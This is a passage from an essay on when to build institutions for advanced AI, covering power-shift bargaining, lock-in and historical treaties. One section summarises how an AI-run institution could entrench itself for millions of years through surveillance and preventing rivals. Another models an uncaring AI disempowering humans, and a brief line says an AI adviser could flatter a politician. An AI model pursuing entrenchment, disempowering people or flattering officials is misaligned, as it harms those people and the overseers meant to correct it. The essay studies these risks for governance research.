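This argument works only if the parties are unsure of their prospects and dislike risk. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2010) doubts that parties are usually so unsure, and thinks most constitutional rules permanently lock in existing advantages. The small American states, for example, knew they were small when they insisted on equal seats in the Senate. Governments today also know who has the most chips and the best AI companies.

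A permanent deal can also be harder to reach. In *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation*, Fearon modelled states that first bargain over a deal and then have to keep it. A long relationship makes cheating easier to deter, but it also gives each side more reason to hold out for better terms, because those terms will last longer. Talks about a permanent division of resources might therefore have to start well before the uncertainty ends.

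People may also give up something before they understand its value. In the 1990s, Russia gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Forethought suggests limiting how much of their future resources people can sign away early. It most favours a deal between the great powers, but considers this the hardest to achieve because whichever side pulled ahead would be tempted to break it.

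### A growing power cannot promise restraint

Suppose two powers, A and B, share an income of $100 billion a year. War would permanently destroy a fifth of that income and give the rest to the winner. Each has a 50% chance of winning today, so each can expect $40 billion a year from war. But A is building data centres quickly and will be more likely to win from next year on. It will then reject any deal that gives it less than it could expect from war.

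| A's chance of winning from next year | Least A will accept per year | Most B can get per year | B's expected income from war now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $40 billion | $60 billion | $40 billion |
| 70% | $56 billion | $44 billion | $40 billion |
| 90% | $72 billion | $28 billion | $40 billion |

If A's chance of winning a war will rise to 70%, B can still do better by keeping the peace. If it will rise to 90%, B can get at most $28 billion a year after this year, which is $12 billion a year less than the $40 billion it expects from attacking now. At a discount rate of 10%, that permanent loss is worth $120 billion. A could offer B the whole $100 billion this year, but that is only $60 billion more than B expects from war. So B attacks now, although a permanent even split would give each of them $50 billion a year.

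An institution that limited A's future power could make the deal work. If inspectors can enter A's data centres and stop A from building enough to raise its chance of winning above 70%, B can get $44 billion a year and has no reason to attack. A benefits too, because it gets $56 billion instead of the $40 billion it could expect from war. But the inspectors have to be in place this year, since next year A would be strong enough to refuse them.

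States have sometimes limited their own gains for this reason, which is how Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation". A state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals gain some too, which gave them less reason to attack. Before 1914, Russia might have liked to promise Austria that it would not push too hard in the Balkans, but nothing would have held it to that promise once it was stronger. Fearon adds that a declining state may attack first because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect to be invaded.

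The speed of the change matters more than its size. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the parties save by not fighting. Suppose A's chance of winning rose from 50% to 90% over ten years, by 4 percentage points a year. By waiting one year, B would permanently lose $3.2 billion a year, which is worth $32 billion. A could cover both that loss and the $40 billion B could expect from war by paying B $72 billion in the first year, and could pay less in later years.

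Advanced AI might shift power much faster. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* estimates a chance above 50% that if only one country developed AI far beyond human ability, it would gain a decisive advantage over all the others. Nobody could then punish that country for breaking earlier treaties, so an institution would have to prevent the sudden shift. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that an agreement among several countries might allow stronger commitments than one country could make alone. It also lists unsolved technical problems that hinder such commitments, including how countries could prove to each other what their AI systems do.

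*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) objects that no realistic commitment between two states can change their incentives when they believe their survival is at stake. It argues that both would prefer cooperation to a race that might destroy them, so each needs confidence that the other will cooperate. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, describes another objection, by the political scientists Debs and Monteiro. If one state can see its rival's military investments before they take effect, it can threaten to attack in time, and the rival won't make them. War then requires some uncertainty about what the rival is building. Both objections suggest that inspections would do more good than penalties, but states would still have to agree on inspections before the balance of power shifted.

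### People may lose their bargaining power

Workers who can shut down a country this year may not be able to next year, so a promise of higher wages is worth less to them than the right to vote, which they can still use after the strike ends. Powell finds the same mechanism in Acemoglu and Robinson's model of democratic transitions, in which the rich cannot credibly promise to keep sharing their wealth after the threat of revolution passes.

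Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment suggests that AI could permanently remove this kind of leverage. Mohseni models how much leverage people need. Suppose they would need 10% of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. An AI system that doesn't care about them will leave them that much only if refusing would reduce its output by more than 10%. A deal is possible if it would lose 30% without their work, but not if it would lose only 4% without their work and another 3% through sabotage, for a total of 7%. As the AI's output grows, the same sabotage also destroys a smaller share of it.

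This doesn't require hostility. The United States lost most of its horse and mule population after tractors and motor vehicles replaced the animals, although farmers weren't hostile to them. The model also applies if AI remains an obedient tool, with the people who control it taking the AI's place. If AI depends on something that only a few people control, such as the supply of chips, that doesn't help most people, because only those few have the leverage.

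Some critics think humans would be safe without leverage because supporting them would take only a small share of a rich economy's resources. Mohseni replies that this makes it easier for an AI to be generous but gives an uncaring one no reason to be. Others point out that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts this if the AI wants nothing that people have, but thinks an AI with open-ended goals would probably compete with them for land, energy and materials.

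A more serious objection is that institutions people create while they hold power may stop working once they lose it. A constitution can guarantee every citizen an income, but someone has to make the payments. Mohseni grants that laws would protect people if they still bound the AI, but notes that enforcement might depend on another AI or on a constraint inside the AI itself. Besides writing human rights into law early, people would then have to make sure, while they could still halt the transition, that the AI systems enforcing those rights would keep doing so.

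### The first institutions could last

Governments have always depended on people who die, change their minds or rebel. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could free an institution from all three. They describe how it might last for millions of years:

1. **Preserve the founders' values.** The institution stores whole minds that understand what its founders wanted, and consults them about new questions. It keeps copies in many places. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of corruption in a given year, the chance that most of five copies would fail in the same year would be about 1 in 100,000.
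2. **Automate the work.** AI systems that share the institution's goals do every job it depends on, including policing and defence.
3. **Prevent drift.** Experience might change an AI system's goals. The institution can therefore reset its systems to tested versions, have less experienced copies supervise them, and start fresh copies of the original minds for important decisions.
4. **Stop outside threats.** The institution watches everyone else closely enough to prevent them from building weapons of mass destruction, becoming a rival power or escaping into space.

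All this assumes AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, and that reliably pursues the goals it is given. It also assumes that the institution already dominates the world militarily and economically. Such dominance would make it easier for the institution to keep its AI systems loyal, because it could ban more capable rivals and take as long as it liked over safety checks.

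Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the first and last steps solid. They are less sure that anyone could align AI systems with an institution's goals and keep those goals from drifting. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since an institution could halt economic and intellectual change. Setting aside the possibility of meeting aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. They argue only that such stability is feasible, and do not predict that anyone will choose it.

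Longer life for rulers might do less to make a regime permanent than automation that replaces the human supporters who can turn against them. Caplan argued that succession was the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But *AGI and Lock-in* also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing.

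The case for acting early is that a dominant group could entrench itself in stages, first protecting itself for a few decades and then using that time to secure itself for centuries. Leaders might have to do this just to survive, because fast AI could bring many upheavals within a human lifetime. Arrangements they meant to be temporary could then become permanent.

But durability is also a reason to wait, because a bad institution would last as long as a good one. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests making an institution resistant to all change except from accepted sources, such as voting or moral reflection. An institution founded before advanced AI also might not be the one that lasts. A treaty body with forty inspectors would not be dominant, so it would affect the distant future only if whoever later became dominant chose to keep it or build on it.

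### If the change is slow

Only the argument about growing powers depends on the change being fast. If a shift that could happen in one year took ten instead, rivals could compensate each other along the way, and ordinary diplomacy might be enough.

Reaching an agreement before anyone knows who will win is urgent only if one side will eventually win permanently. A slow race would give the sides more time, but they would still have a deadline. If the lead kept changing hands, each side would still want insurance against losing, so they could agree later.

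The durability argument applies only if one power or alliance becomes dominant, which could happen quickly or slowly. If it happens slowly, the argument is a weaker reason to hurry, because people would have more time to choose an institution that deserved to last.

Selection and the loss of bargaining power can also happen slowly. If the minds in the voting example doubled every ten and twenty years instead of every one and two months, the majority that wanted the tax would still disappear, but it would take about 130 years. A reversal would remove the deadline. Mohseni allows that new kinds of work for humans might keep appearing, so AI might continue to depend on people. In a slow transition without a reversal, people would have more time to act than in a fast one, but they might find it harder to agree on when to start.

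## Why might it be better to wait?

Anyone who starts early has to guess what the problem will look like. Suppose a government had found Hanson's 1994 essay on emulations convincing and spent the next thirty years preparing to license brain scanners. It would now have many experts on scanning and few people who understand the AI agents that arrived instead.

### What distance hides

Early work may address the wrong risk, or the wrong part of the right one, a problem the philosopher Toby Ord calls nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Ord also notes that somebody else might have done the work anyway, or later tools might have made it easy. He guesses that specific research done early could be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

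Four other factors favour starting early. Ord was writing about research and careers, but all five factors also apply to institutions, such as an inspectorate for data centres.

| Factor | Favours | Effect on an inspectorate |
|---|---|---|
| Nearsightedness | Waiting | Inspectors may learn to search large sites when the danger comes from many small ones. |
| Course setting | Starting early | If governments are planning the wrong kind of body, they can change their plans more cheaply before they hire its staff. |
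| Self-improvement | Starting early | An inspector who trains this year can use the training every year afterwards. |
| Growth | Starting early | If ten inspectors each train one newcomer a year, and the newcomers do the same, there will be 320 after five years. |
| Serial depth | Starting early | Governments must agree on access before inspectors can enter a site, and inspectors must enter sites before they can improve their methods. |

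Ord thinks early work on growth or on choosing a direction could be worth ten times as much as other work. He is least sure about serial depth, the need to do some steps one after another, because examples from business suggest a lead of only a couple of years. Treaties probably need a longer lead, since hiring more lawyers won't make a parliament ratify one sooner.

Ord's essay relied on a survey in which experts gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among leading researchers, so he expected 25 to 35 years before most of the risk. He recommended building general capacity for a decade before doing more specific work, and that decade ended in 2024. Many forecasts now also put human-level AI sooner, which weakens both sides of his comparison. A nearer problem is easier to see, but capacity has less time to grow, so the ten inspectors would number only 40 after two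 years.

Waiting also teaches only some things. Convergence Analysis, a research group, distinguishes learning that happens anyway from learning that comes from trying things. A government that waits will find out what the next AI models can do, but it will find out how often inspectors overlook hidden servers only if someone hides some and sends inspectors to look.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can easily change its course, but they don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they learn enough, people usually depend on the technology, which makes changing it slow and expensive. When scientists worked out in the 1950s how car exhaust produced smog in Los Angeles, millions of people already drove to work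 and a large industry depended on them.

The environmental lawyer Edward Parson thinks people often overstate the dilemma. His *Social Control of Technological Risks* points to several kinds of risk that rich democracies have handled fairly well. The harms of a new engine may be familiar, because chemists already know what burning fuel gives off. Nobody could reliably calculate the risks of nuclear power or aviation, but a limited number of competent organisations ran these technologies and built in several layers of protection. Governments can also pause dangerous research more easily than a product in wide use, because they fund much of that research.

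Parson finds that a technology is harder to control when its harm depends on how people respond to it, or when one name, such as "AI", covers many different technologies. The coordination problems discussed here have both difficulties, but some are easier to foresee than others. People could foresee with simple arithmetic that copying could bankrupt a guaranteed income, but researchers had to run experiments to learn which remedies help teams of agents. Ignorance is therefore a much better reason for delaying rules for teams of agents than for delaying a rule about benefits for copies.

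Parson adds that late control counts as success only if the damage doesn't become sudden or irreversible in the meantime. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) makes a similar point about systems in which one failure sets off others, where a well-informed intervention may come too late to work.

Collingridge proposed remedies for the dilemma, though Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that many people cite it without engaging with them. He advised keeping several options open, deciding in small steps and preferring technologies whose mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to correct. He listed long lead times, large units and heavy capital costs among the signs of an inflexible technology. Institutions can be inflexible for similar reasons. A single world inspectorate that takes fifteen years to negotiate would be much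 harder to correct than several national testing offices. Genus and Stirling also discuss critics who think the division into early and late stages is too simple, because people can study and adjust a technology while it develops.

### The damage a bad institution can do

A badly designed early institution can leave people worse off than if they had waited, whereas a merely useless one would waste little more than its budget.

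Some AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. An article in Lawfare argues that early laws tied to a particular technology tend to be brittle, and that one such threshold will soon cover many more models than its drafters intended. A threshold can also miss the models it was meant to cover. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, if legislators set the threshold at the amount used to train a dangerous model today, a developer could train an equally dangerous one three years later with about a twenty-seventh of the computing. Lowering the threshold would cover that model, but also many harmless ones. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, told Wiblin that he would rather regulate companies than individual models.

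Regulators may also come to serve the companies they regulate, which economists call capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites this danger in arguing that the law should not chase technology, however fast it moves. An early AI regulator would be vulnerable because the leading companies know most about their own systems and would have to help design the tests. Those companies might favour expensive tests, since a $10 million test hardly matters to a company with $10 billion in sales but could keep a small rival out of the market.

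Waiting might not reduce the risk that companies capture the regulator. Collingridge's dilemma arises partly because powerful interests grow up around a technology, and companies that have become ten times larger can lobby a new regulator harder. The risk of capture is a reason to care about who funds and staffs a regulator, whether it is set up now or later.

An institution built early could also give false reassurance. Suppose a country's intelligence service detects 60% of a rival's attempts to cheat. An international inspectorate then opens and detects 30%, so the country relaxes and cuts its own service until it also detects only 30%. If the two work independently, they miss 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of attempts and detect 51%, which leaves the country less safe than before. Parson similarly doubts expert reviews of gene-splicing and particle accelerators, because the experts knew so little about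 the worst outcomes that their reviews may have been closer to a ritual than a safety check.

A poor institution can also crowd out a better one. Once the poor one has a budget, a staff and a legal mandate, a government has to abolish or rebuild it to get something better. Moës, a policy researcher quoted by Convergence Analysis, expects the first AI laws to limit what later ones can do. Moës sees this as a reason to get involved early, because somebody will write those laws. *Law Proofing the Future* counts hundreds of US federal proposals a year aimed at particular technological threats, so people who stay out of the process may get a bad early law instead of no law.

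The most serious harm is abuse of power. A body that can search every data centre for a hidden army can also search for political opponents. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that surveillance that can catch bioterrorists or coup plotters could also help an authoritarian government find dissenters. AI might also let an institution outlast any that exists today, so the risk of abuse is a strong reason not to grant sweeping powers before anyone knows how to limit them. It is a much weaker reason to oppose an office that tests AI models and publishes the results.

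Some advocates of early rules rely on maximin, the principle of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Another article in Lawfare applies it to AI, on the grounds that AI's future is uncertain and most experts see a substantial risk of catastrophe. Maximin supports modest safety requirements, because their worst likely effect is to slow some useful products. It doesn't clearly support a singleton, because the worst outcome there is permanent oppression.

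### Waiting for a concrete problem

Hanson, who has spent decades describing a world of emulations, is one of the most persistent advocates of waiting. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he expects AI to develop much as energy and transport did, with many competing suppliers and gradual improvement. He expects people to deal with most problems as they appear. If a taxi company's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers, the company would notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole firm or army could do more damage before its owners regained control, but owners already face that risk from human managers. Liability insurance could compensate bystanders.

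Robin Hanson thinks people have usually needed to know the details of a system before they could control it. Until those details are known, people could invest their money and pay for more analysis later. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he imagines asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction. They could have founded a field of study, but it would have had nothing useful to do for centuries. He also worries that if experts raise the alarm too early, the public will learn to ignore them before the danger is real.

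Hanson makes an exception if progress is very "lumpy", so that one AI system suddenly overtakes everything else. People would then have to prepare in advance, without knowing when the jump would come. He considers this unlikely because most innovation consists of many small advances. Even in academic research, the few most cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations.

Hanson's advice depends heavily on how much time is left. In 2019, he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which now looks much less plausible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that in about 18 months, AI models went from doing little better than guessing on a set of difficult science questions to outscoring PhD-level experts. Hanson's test for when to start is whether the time needed to build a field roughly matches the time until people need it. By that test, it may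 already be time to start work on the institutions that take longest to build.

*AI Risk Again* predicts a transition lasting about a decade, after which the economy may double every few months. Hanson thinks a decade is long enough for ordinary testing to reveal faults in AI systems. But developers can patch a program on their own, while fixing a treaty requires the consent of governments that may be benefiting from its faults.

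Smooth progress wouldn't remove all the danger either. In the earlier example of a vote on taxing workaholic minds, steady growth alone eliminated the majority. Insurance helps when a court can make someone pay, but no court can reliably force a great power to compensate a country it has conquered.

*Cochrane's Law* quotes the economist John Cochrane, who argues that people have always had time to learn about a technology's dangers and correct them. His examples include looms, cars, aeroplanes and nuclear power. That record is a good reason to doubt most predictions of disaster. However, none of those technologies could vote, replace the regulator's staff or make a government independent of its citizens, so people could still correct their mistakes. Advanced AI might change that.

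### Could advanced AI design better institutions?

If advanced AI becomes much better than people at law, economics and negotiation, institutions designed today may soon look primitive. In the interview with Wiblin, Ball asks why anyone should extend ageing institutions when AI might make new kinds possible. This is a stronger argument for waiting than our present ignorance alone provides, because later designers would be more capable as well as better informed.

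*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, examines this argument in detail, starting with an estimate of how fast AI could change the world. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. At the rates in the paper, the computing needed to run an AI system of a given ability falls tenfold a year, while the computing available grows 2.5-fold. Companies can therefore run about 25 times as many equally capable systems each year. Once AI did as much research as people, total research effort would start to grow at something closer to AI's rate.

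Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that research effort would have to grow at least 600-fold to produce a century of progress in a decade. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in their conservative scenario, effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

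Human institutions would not speed up as events did. If the events of the past century had happened ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this speedup to living through the century at its normal pace while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some work should wait. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, extra searching by hand is useful only until then. They also see limited value in preparing now for advanced nanotechnology, or for technology that reshapes people's preferences, because both will probably arrive late. They still want a few people to develop expertise in these areas.

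The case for waiting is weaker when a problem would arrive before AI that can solve it. For example, a group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country. More capable AI would come later, but the group would control it and could stop it from restoring the old constitution.

They also reject waiting when the opportunity to act will close. The uncertainty about who will win, discussed earlier, creates one such opportunity. There are two others:

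- **Precedents.** Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and these could affect how many countries later build drone armies. The paper also expects major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last significant one has lasted almost sixty years with little change.
- **Delays.** Treaties can take years to negotiate, and AI might not speed this up much. Politicians and chief executives also hold office for years, so choices made now partly determine who will be in charge when advanced AI arrives.

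Acting early can sometimes give people more time to decide. Governments could agree not to send probes to settle other star systems for now, which would leave the question of who should own those systems to people with better advice. They could also help officials get advice from AI sooner. Many officials who handle sensitive work cannot easily use the best AI models, and changing the security and procurement rules takes time. If events move very fast, having AI help a few months earlier could matter a great deal.

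Institutions may have more time for trial and error if Hanson is right that innovation depends on many small, complementary improvements, since a shortage of any of them could hold back progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that some fields, such as mathematics and computer science, need few experiments and could make up for slower ones. This supports their estimate of average progress. But a threat to a particular institution may depend on a slow field, as an automated army would depend on robotics, so the average is a poor guide to when that institution must be ready.

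Ball accepts that AI will transform government but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Whether he is right depends on why a good institution doesn't already exist. Sometimes nobody knows how to design one. For example, nobody has a satisfactory way to count the votes of minds that split and merge, though a cleverer designer might find one. In other cases a decent design already exists, and the harder part is getting the parties to agree to it. An AI adviser might quickly draft an excellent treaty, but a country almost sure of winning the race would still refuse an even split.

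Leaving the design to AI would also need preparation. According to the paper, an AI adviser could flatter a politician and serve their ambitions, or it could refuse to help with anything that harms the public. It might advise everyone or only a few company leaders. Rivals would also have to agree on an adviser they both trusted, and a side whose AI was far ahead might have less reason to agree.

One of the paper's proposals, starting the acceleration earlier, conflicts with the others. The aim is to spread progress over more years and make its fastest period less extreme. That might give people more time with good AI advice, but it would leave less time to prepare beforehand, which would most affect treaties and training programmes with long lead times.

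### Delaying a rule without delaying the ability to make one

Ball's own position shows that governments can act on some things now and wait on others. In *The Timing of AI Regulation*, he opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the most capable models. He argued that clear evidence of danger, if it emerged, would lead to a better law, probably a federal one. He later supported its successor, SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. SB 53 gives the government more information while leaving most decisions about how to build AI for later.

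Suppose it takes five years to create a competent agency and one more year to write a rule, and a problem becomes clear in year 5 and severe in year 8. A government that waits until year 5 to start will have its rule in year 11, three years too late. If it starts the agency in year 0, it can have a rule in force in year 6 and keep most of the benefit of waiting, because the agency doesn't have to choose a rule until the problem is clear in year 5.

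*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes a similar way out of Collingridge's dilemma, which is to keep regulation flexible enough to change as people learn. The other way out it describes is to study possible futures early, including which rules people living in them would accept. Parson also wants regulators to be able to tighten, loosen or redirect controls as knowledge improves. He admits that this would move some power from elected bodies to experts, raising questions about accountability. An agency with staff and legal authority may also look for reasons to use them, so building capacity early still carries some of the risks of making rules early.

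If governments wait for evidence without some capacity to collect it, that evidence may never appear. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding too much evidence before regulating can lead governments to systematically neglect certain risks. AI companies hold much of the relevant evidence and may have little reason to publish it. People who want to see a concrete danger before they support restrictions therefore have a reason to support reporting requirements now.

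## What happened to institutions that were built ahead of their problem?

Governments have sometimes written rules for a technology before anyone could profit from it. These cases are the nearest thing to a test of the arguments for building early and for waiting. The useful facts about each are what the negotiators foresaw, how far off the capability was, what they agreed, and whether the agreement held once somebody could gain by breaking it. Lead times here run from a government's first proposal to the date the rules took legal effect. This makes some institutions look faster to set up than they were, because a treaty can be in force for decades before the body it creates has much to do.

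### An offer from the only country with the bomb

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, starting with the uranium mines. Under his plan, no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its own bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union proposed that countries destroy their bombs first and work out the controls afterwards.

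The Baruch Plan's forecast was right, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the plan at the end of 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

By then the race had already started. The historian David Holloway describes in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) how Stalin set up a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own research. If the authority had later collapsed, the Americans would still have known how to build a bomb and the Soviets would not. The proposal came before a second country had the bomb, but too late for a bargain that depends on nobody knowing who will lead.

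### Bans on things few people wanted

By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. In 1952 Argentines at Hope Bay fired a machine gun over the heads of a British landing party. The United States and the Soviet Union had made no claims but reserved the right to make them, and each worried about what the other might build there. A 1948 American proposal for joint administration had failed. In 1957 and 1958 scientists from twelve countries worked on the continent during an international research programme, and the United States invited the other eleven governments to negotiate. They signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959, nineteen months after the invitation.

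The Antarctic Treaty bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions. Under Article IV, countries don't have to give up their existing territorial claims, but they can't make new ones, and nothing they do while the treaty is in force can strengthen a claim. This removed one of the main reasons for building bases. Article VII lets the treaty's decision-making members inspect any station at any time, so a hidden base would probably not stay hidden for long.

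The Antarctic Treaty did not cover mining. After oil prices jumped in the 1970s, the parties spent six years negotiating a convention to license it, which they adopted in 1988. Australia and France turned against the convention the following year, and in 1991 the parties agreed to ban mining instead. From 2048 any decision-making member can call a conference to review the ban. The rules therefore became stricter after they first faced commercial interest, though nobody had found a deposit that would be profitable to mine. Fishing is a harder test because krill and toothfish are already profitable to catch. A separate commission regulates fishing by consensus, which has allowed China and Russia to repeatedly block new protected areas.

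President Eisenhower proposed similar principles for space in 1960. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from putting nuclear weapons in orbit and from claiming the Moon or any other celestial body as territory. Either superpower could have orbited a bomb by then, but a missile in a silo was cheaper, more accurate and easier to control. The Soviet Union tested a missile that entered orbit but came down before completing a full circuit, and the American government chose not to call this a violation. There is no public evidence that any country has stationed a nuclear weapon in orbit. In 2024, American officials accused Russia of developing a satellite to carry one. Russia denied it, then vetoed a Security Council resolution restating the ban.

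The ban on blinding laser weapons came much closer in time to the problem it addressed. Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject in 1986. By 1995 a Chinese company was advertising a portable laser that could injure eyes, and the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser to target enemy optics, which critics said could also blind soldiers. That October the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering, adopted a protocol against lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The Pentagon cancelled the rifle-mounted laser the same month.

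The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons bans using these weapons and handing them to others, but not developing or owning them, and it does not provide for inspections. Even so, no army has openly adopted one. Armies gave up little, because they kept lasers for measuring distance, guiding bombs and disabling sensors. The protocol also exempts blindness caused as a side effect of these uses.

### Sharing out wealth that nobody had yet

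The Outer Space Treaty forbids territorial claims but does not settle who owns what a company digs up. The Moon Agreement of 1979 was meant to fill this gap. It makes the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and commits its members to setting up a regime for mining them when mining "is about to become feasible". In principle, this was a sensible compromise between building an institution early and waiting, because it left the details to people who would know more.

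The Moon Agreement has fewer than twenty member states, none of which has sent people into space on its own rockets, and Saudi Arabia withdrew in 2024. The United States passed a law in 2015 that lets its citizens own the space resources they extract, and Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017. Both governments hold that owning extracted lunar ore is different from claiming the ground it came from. The agreement's promise to negotiate mining rules later therefore mainly binds countries that lack the means to mine the Moon.

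Negotiators over the seabed were more ambitious. In 1873 HMS Challenger, a British research ship, found potato-sized lumps of metal ore, called nodules, on the deep seabed. In the 1960s a popular estimate held that a tenth of them could supply some metals for thousands of years. Malta's ambassador to the UN proposed in 1967 that the seabed beyond national waters should belong to everyone. The technology to mine the nodules seemed close. In 1970 an American company tested a system that sucked them up from about 800 metres down (Carboex 2024, *Dreams of Optimizing the Ocean*).

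The resulting regime, Part XI of the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention, created an International Seabed Authority to license mining and share the proceeds. It limited production, partly to protect countries with mines on land, and required mining companies to pass on their technology. The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign.

Commercial mining did not begin as expected. According to a United Nations account of the convention, the Secretary-General thought eight years after its adoption that mining had receded into the next century, which the negotiators had not envisaged. Governments had also come to trust markets more. In 1994 the General Assembly adopted the *Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. The agreement dropped the production limits and the compulsory transfer of technology, as UNCLOS Debate's *1994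 Amendment* explains. Brown (1995), in *The 1994 Agreement on the Implementation of Part XI*, judged that it in effect substantially amended the mining regime so that the main industrial powers could join. Most of them did, but the United States Senate never gave its consent.

Governments had to rewrite the mining regime before it had regulated a single mine, because they had guessed wrong about when mining would begin, its economics and what rich countries would accept. The mistakes did little damage, since mining had not started when governments corrected them.

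The Authority has existed for 32 years. It adopted rules for exploring for nodules in 2000 but still has none for commercial mining. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), delegates at that session were still divided over royalties, environmental costs, liability and other issues. When they discussed how to price environmental damage, one observer asked, "How can we quantify what we do not yet know?" By the end of the session, 46 countries supported a moratorium or a pause. Researchers who have followed the talks for over ten years expect them to continue into 2027 (RIFS, *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?*, 2026).

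Meanwhile, companies have begun to see a possible profit in seabed mining. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up mining permits under an almost unused American law from 1980. The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, an October 2026 analysis by the news service Mongabay, covers the main area of interest, between Mexico and Hawaii. The area there that companies had received or requested from the United States was about half as large as the area the international community had set aside for mining. Most of the applications had come within a year and a half. Some overlap with sites that the Authority had already contracted out or was holding in reserve, partly for developing countries.

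No commercial deep-sea mining has started anywhere. The American ocean agency certified an exploration application from The Metals Company in 2026, and conservation groups sued over it in September, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported that the company expected a decision on its exploration licence and commercial permit by mid-December. A veteran delegate to the Authority told the Bulletin that mining without internationally agreed rules was once inconceivable but "can no longer be ruled out".

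The unfinished seabed regime has also left a gap in the law on dumping at sea. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, points out that the 1972 London Convention, which controls such dumping, exempted waste from seabed mining because its drafters assumed that a seabed regime would deal with it. More than fifty years later, the seabed regime has no mining rules and the exemption remains. This is a case of the crowding out that critics of early institutions fear. Mathlouthi argues that customary law still obliges states outside the regime to prevent pollution and assess the likely damage before mining.

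### A problem that people could already see

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual example of a successful environmental treaty, and governments did not build it far ahead of its problem. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs, used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. The UN Environment Programme started work on a treaty in 1981, and in 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. When governments signed the protocol two years later, researchers had not yet proved that CFCs caused the loss, but the loss itself was widely known.

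The first version of the Montreal Protocol required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries to 1996. They could act this quickly because the protocol lets a large majority tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers. The new limits bind every party without further ratification. Members also stopped trading in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join, and from 1990 a fund paid poorer countries' costs.

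Ozone depletion was easier to address than most of the problems discussed earlier. A few companies made most of the CFCs, substitutes were within reach, and the damage happened slowly enough to be reversed, although scientists don't expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover fully until the 2060s. Waiting for evidence worked because the evidence came while the damage was still limited.

### The EU AI Act

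The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their intended use, so a system for ranking job applicants would face strict rules and a spam filter would face almost none. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later. A general-purpose chatbot can rank applicants, filter spam and do many other things, so it has no single intended use to classify.

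The EU's drafters were lucky that the AI Act was still under negotiation when it needed a chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and the member states added one before the Act's publication in July 2024. If they had passed the original proposal within a year, they would have had to amend a finished law to add it.

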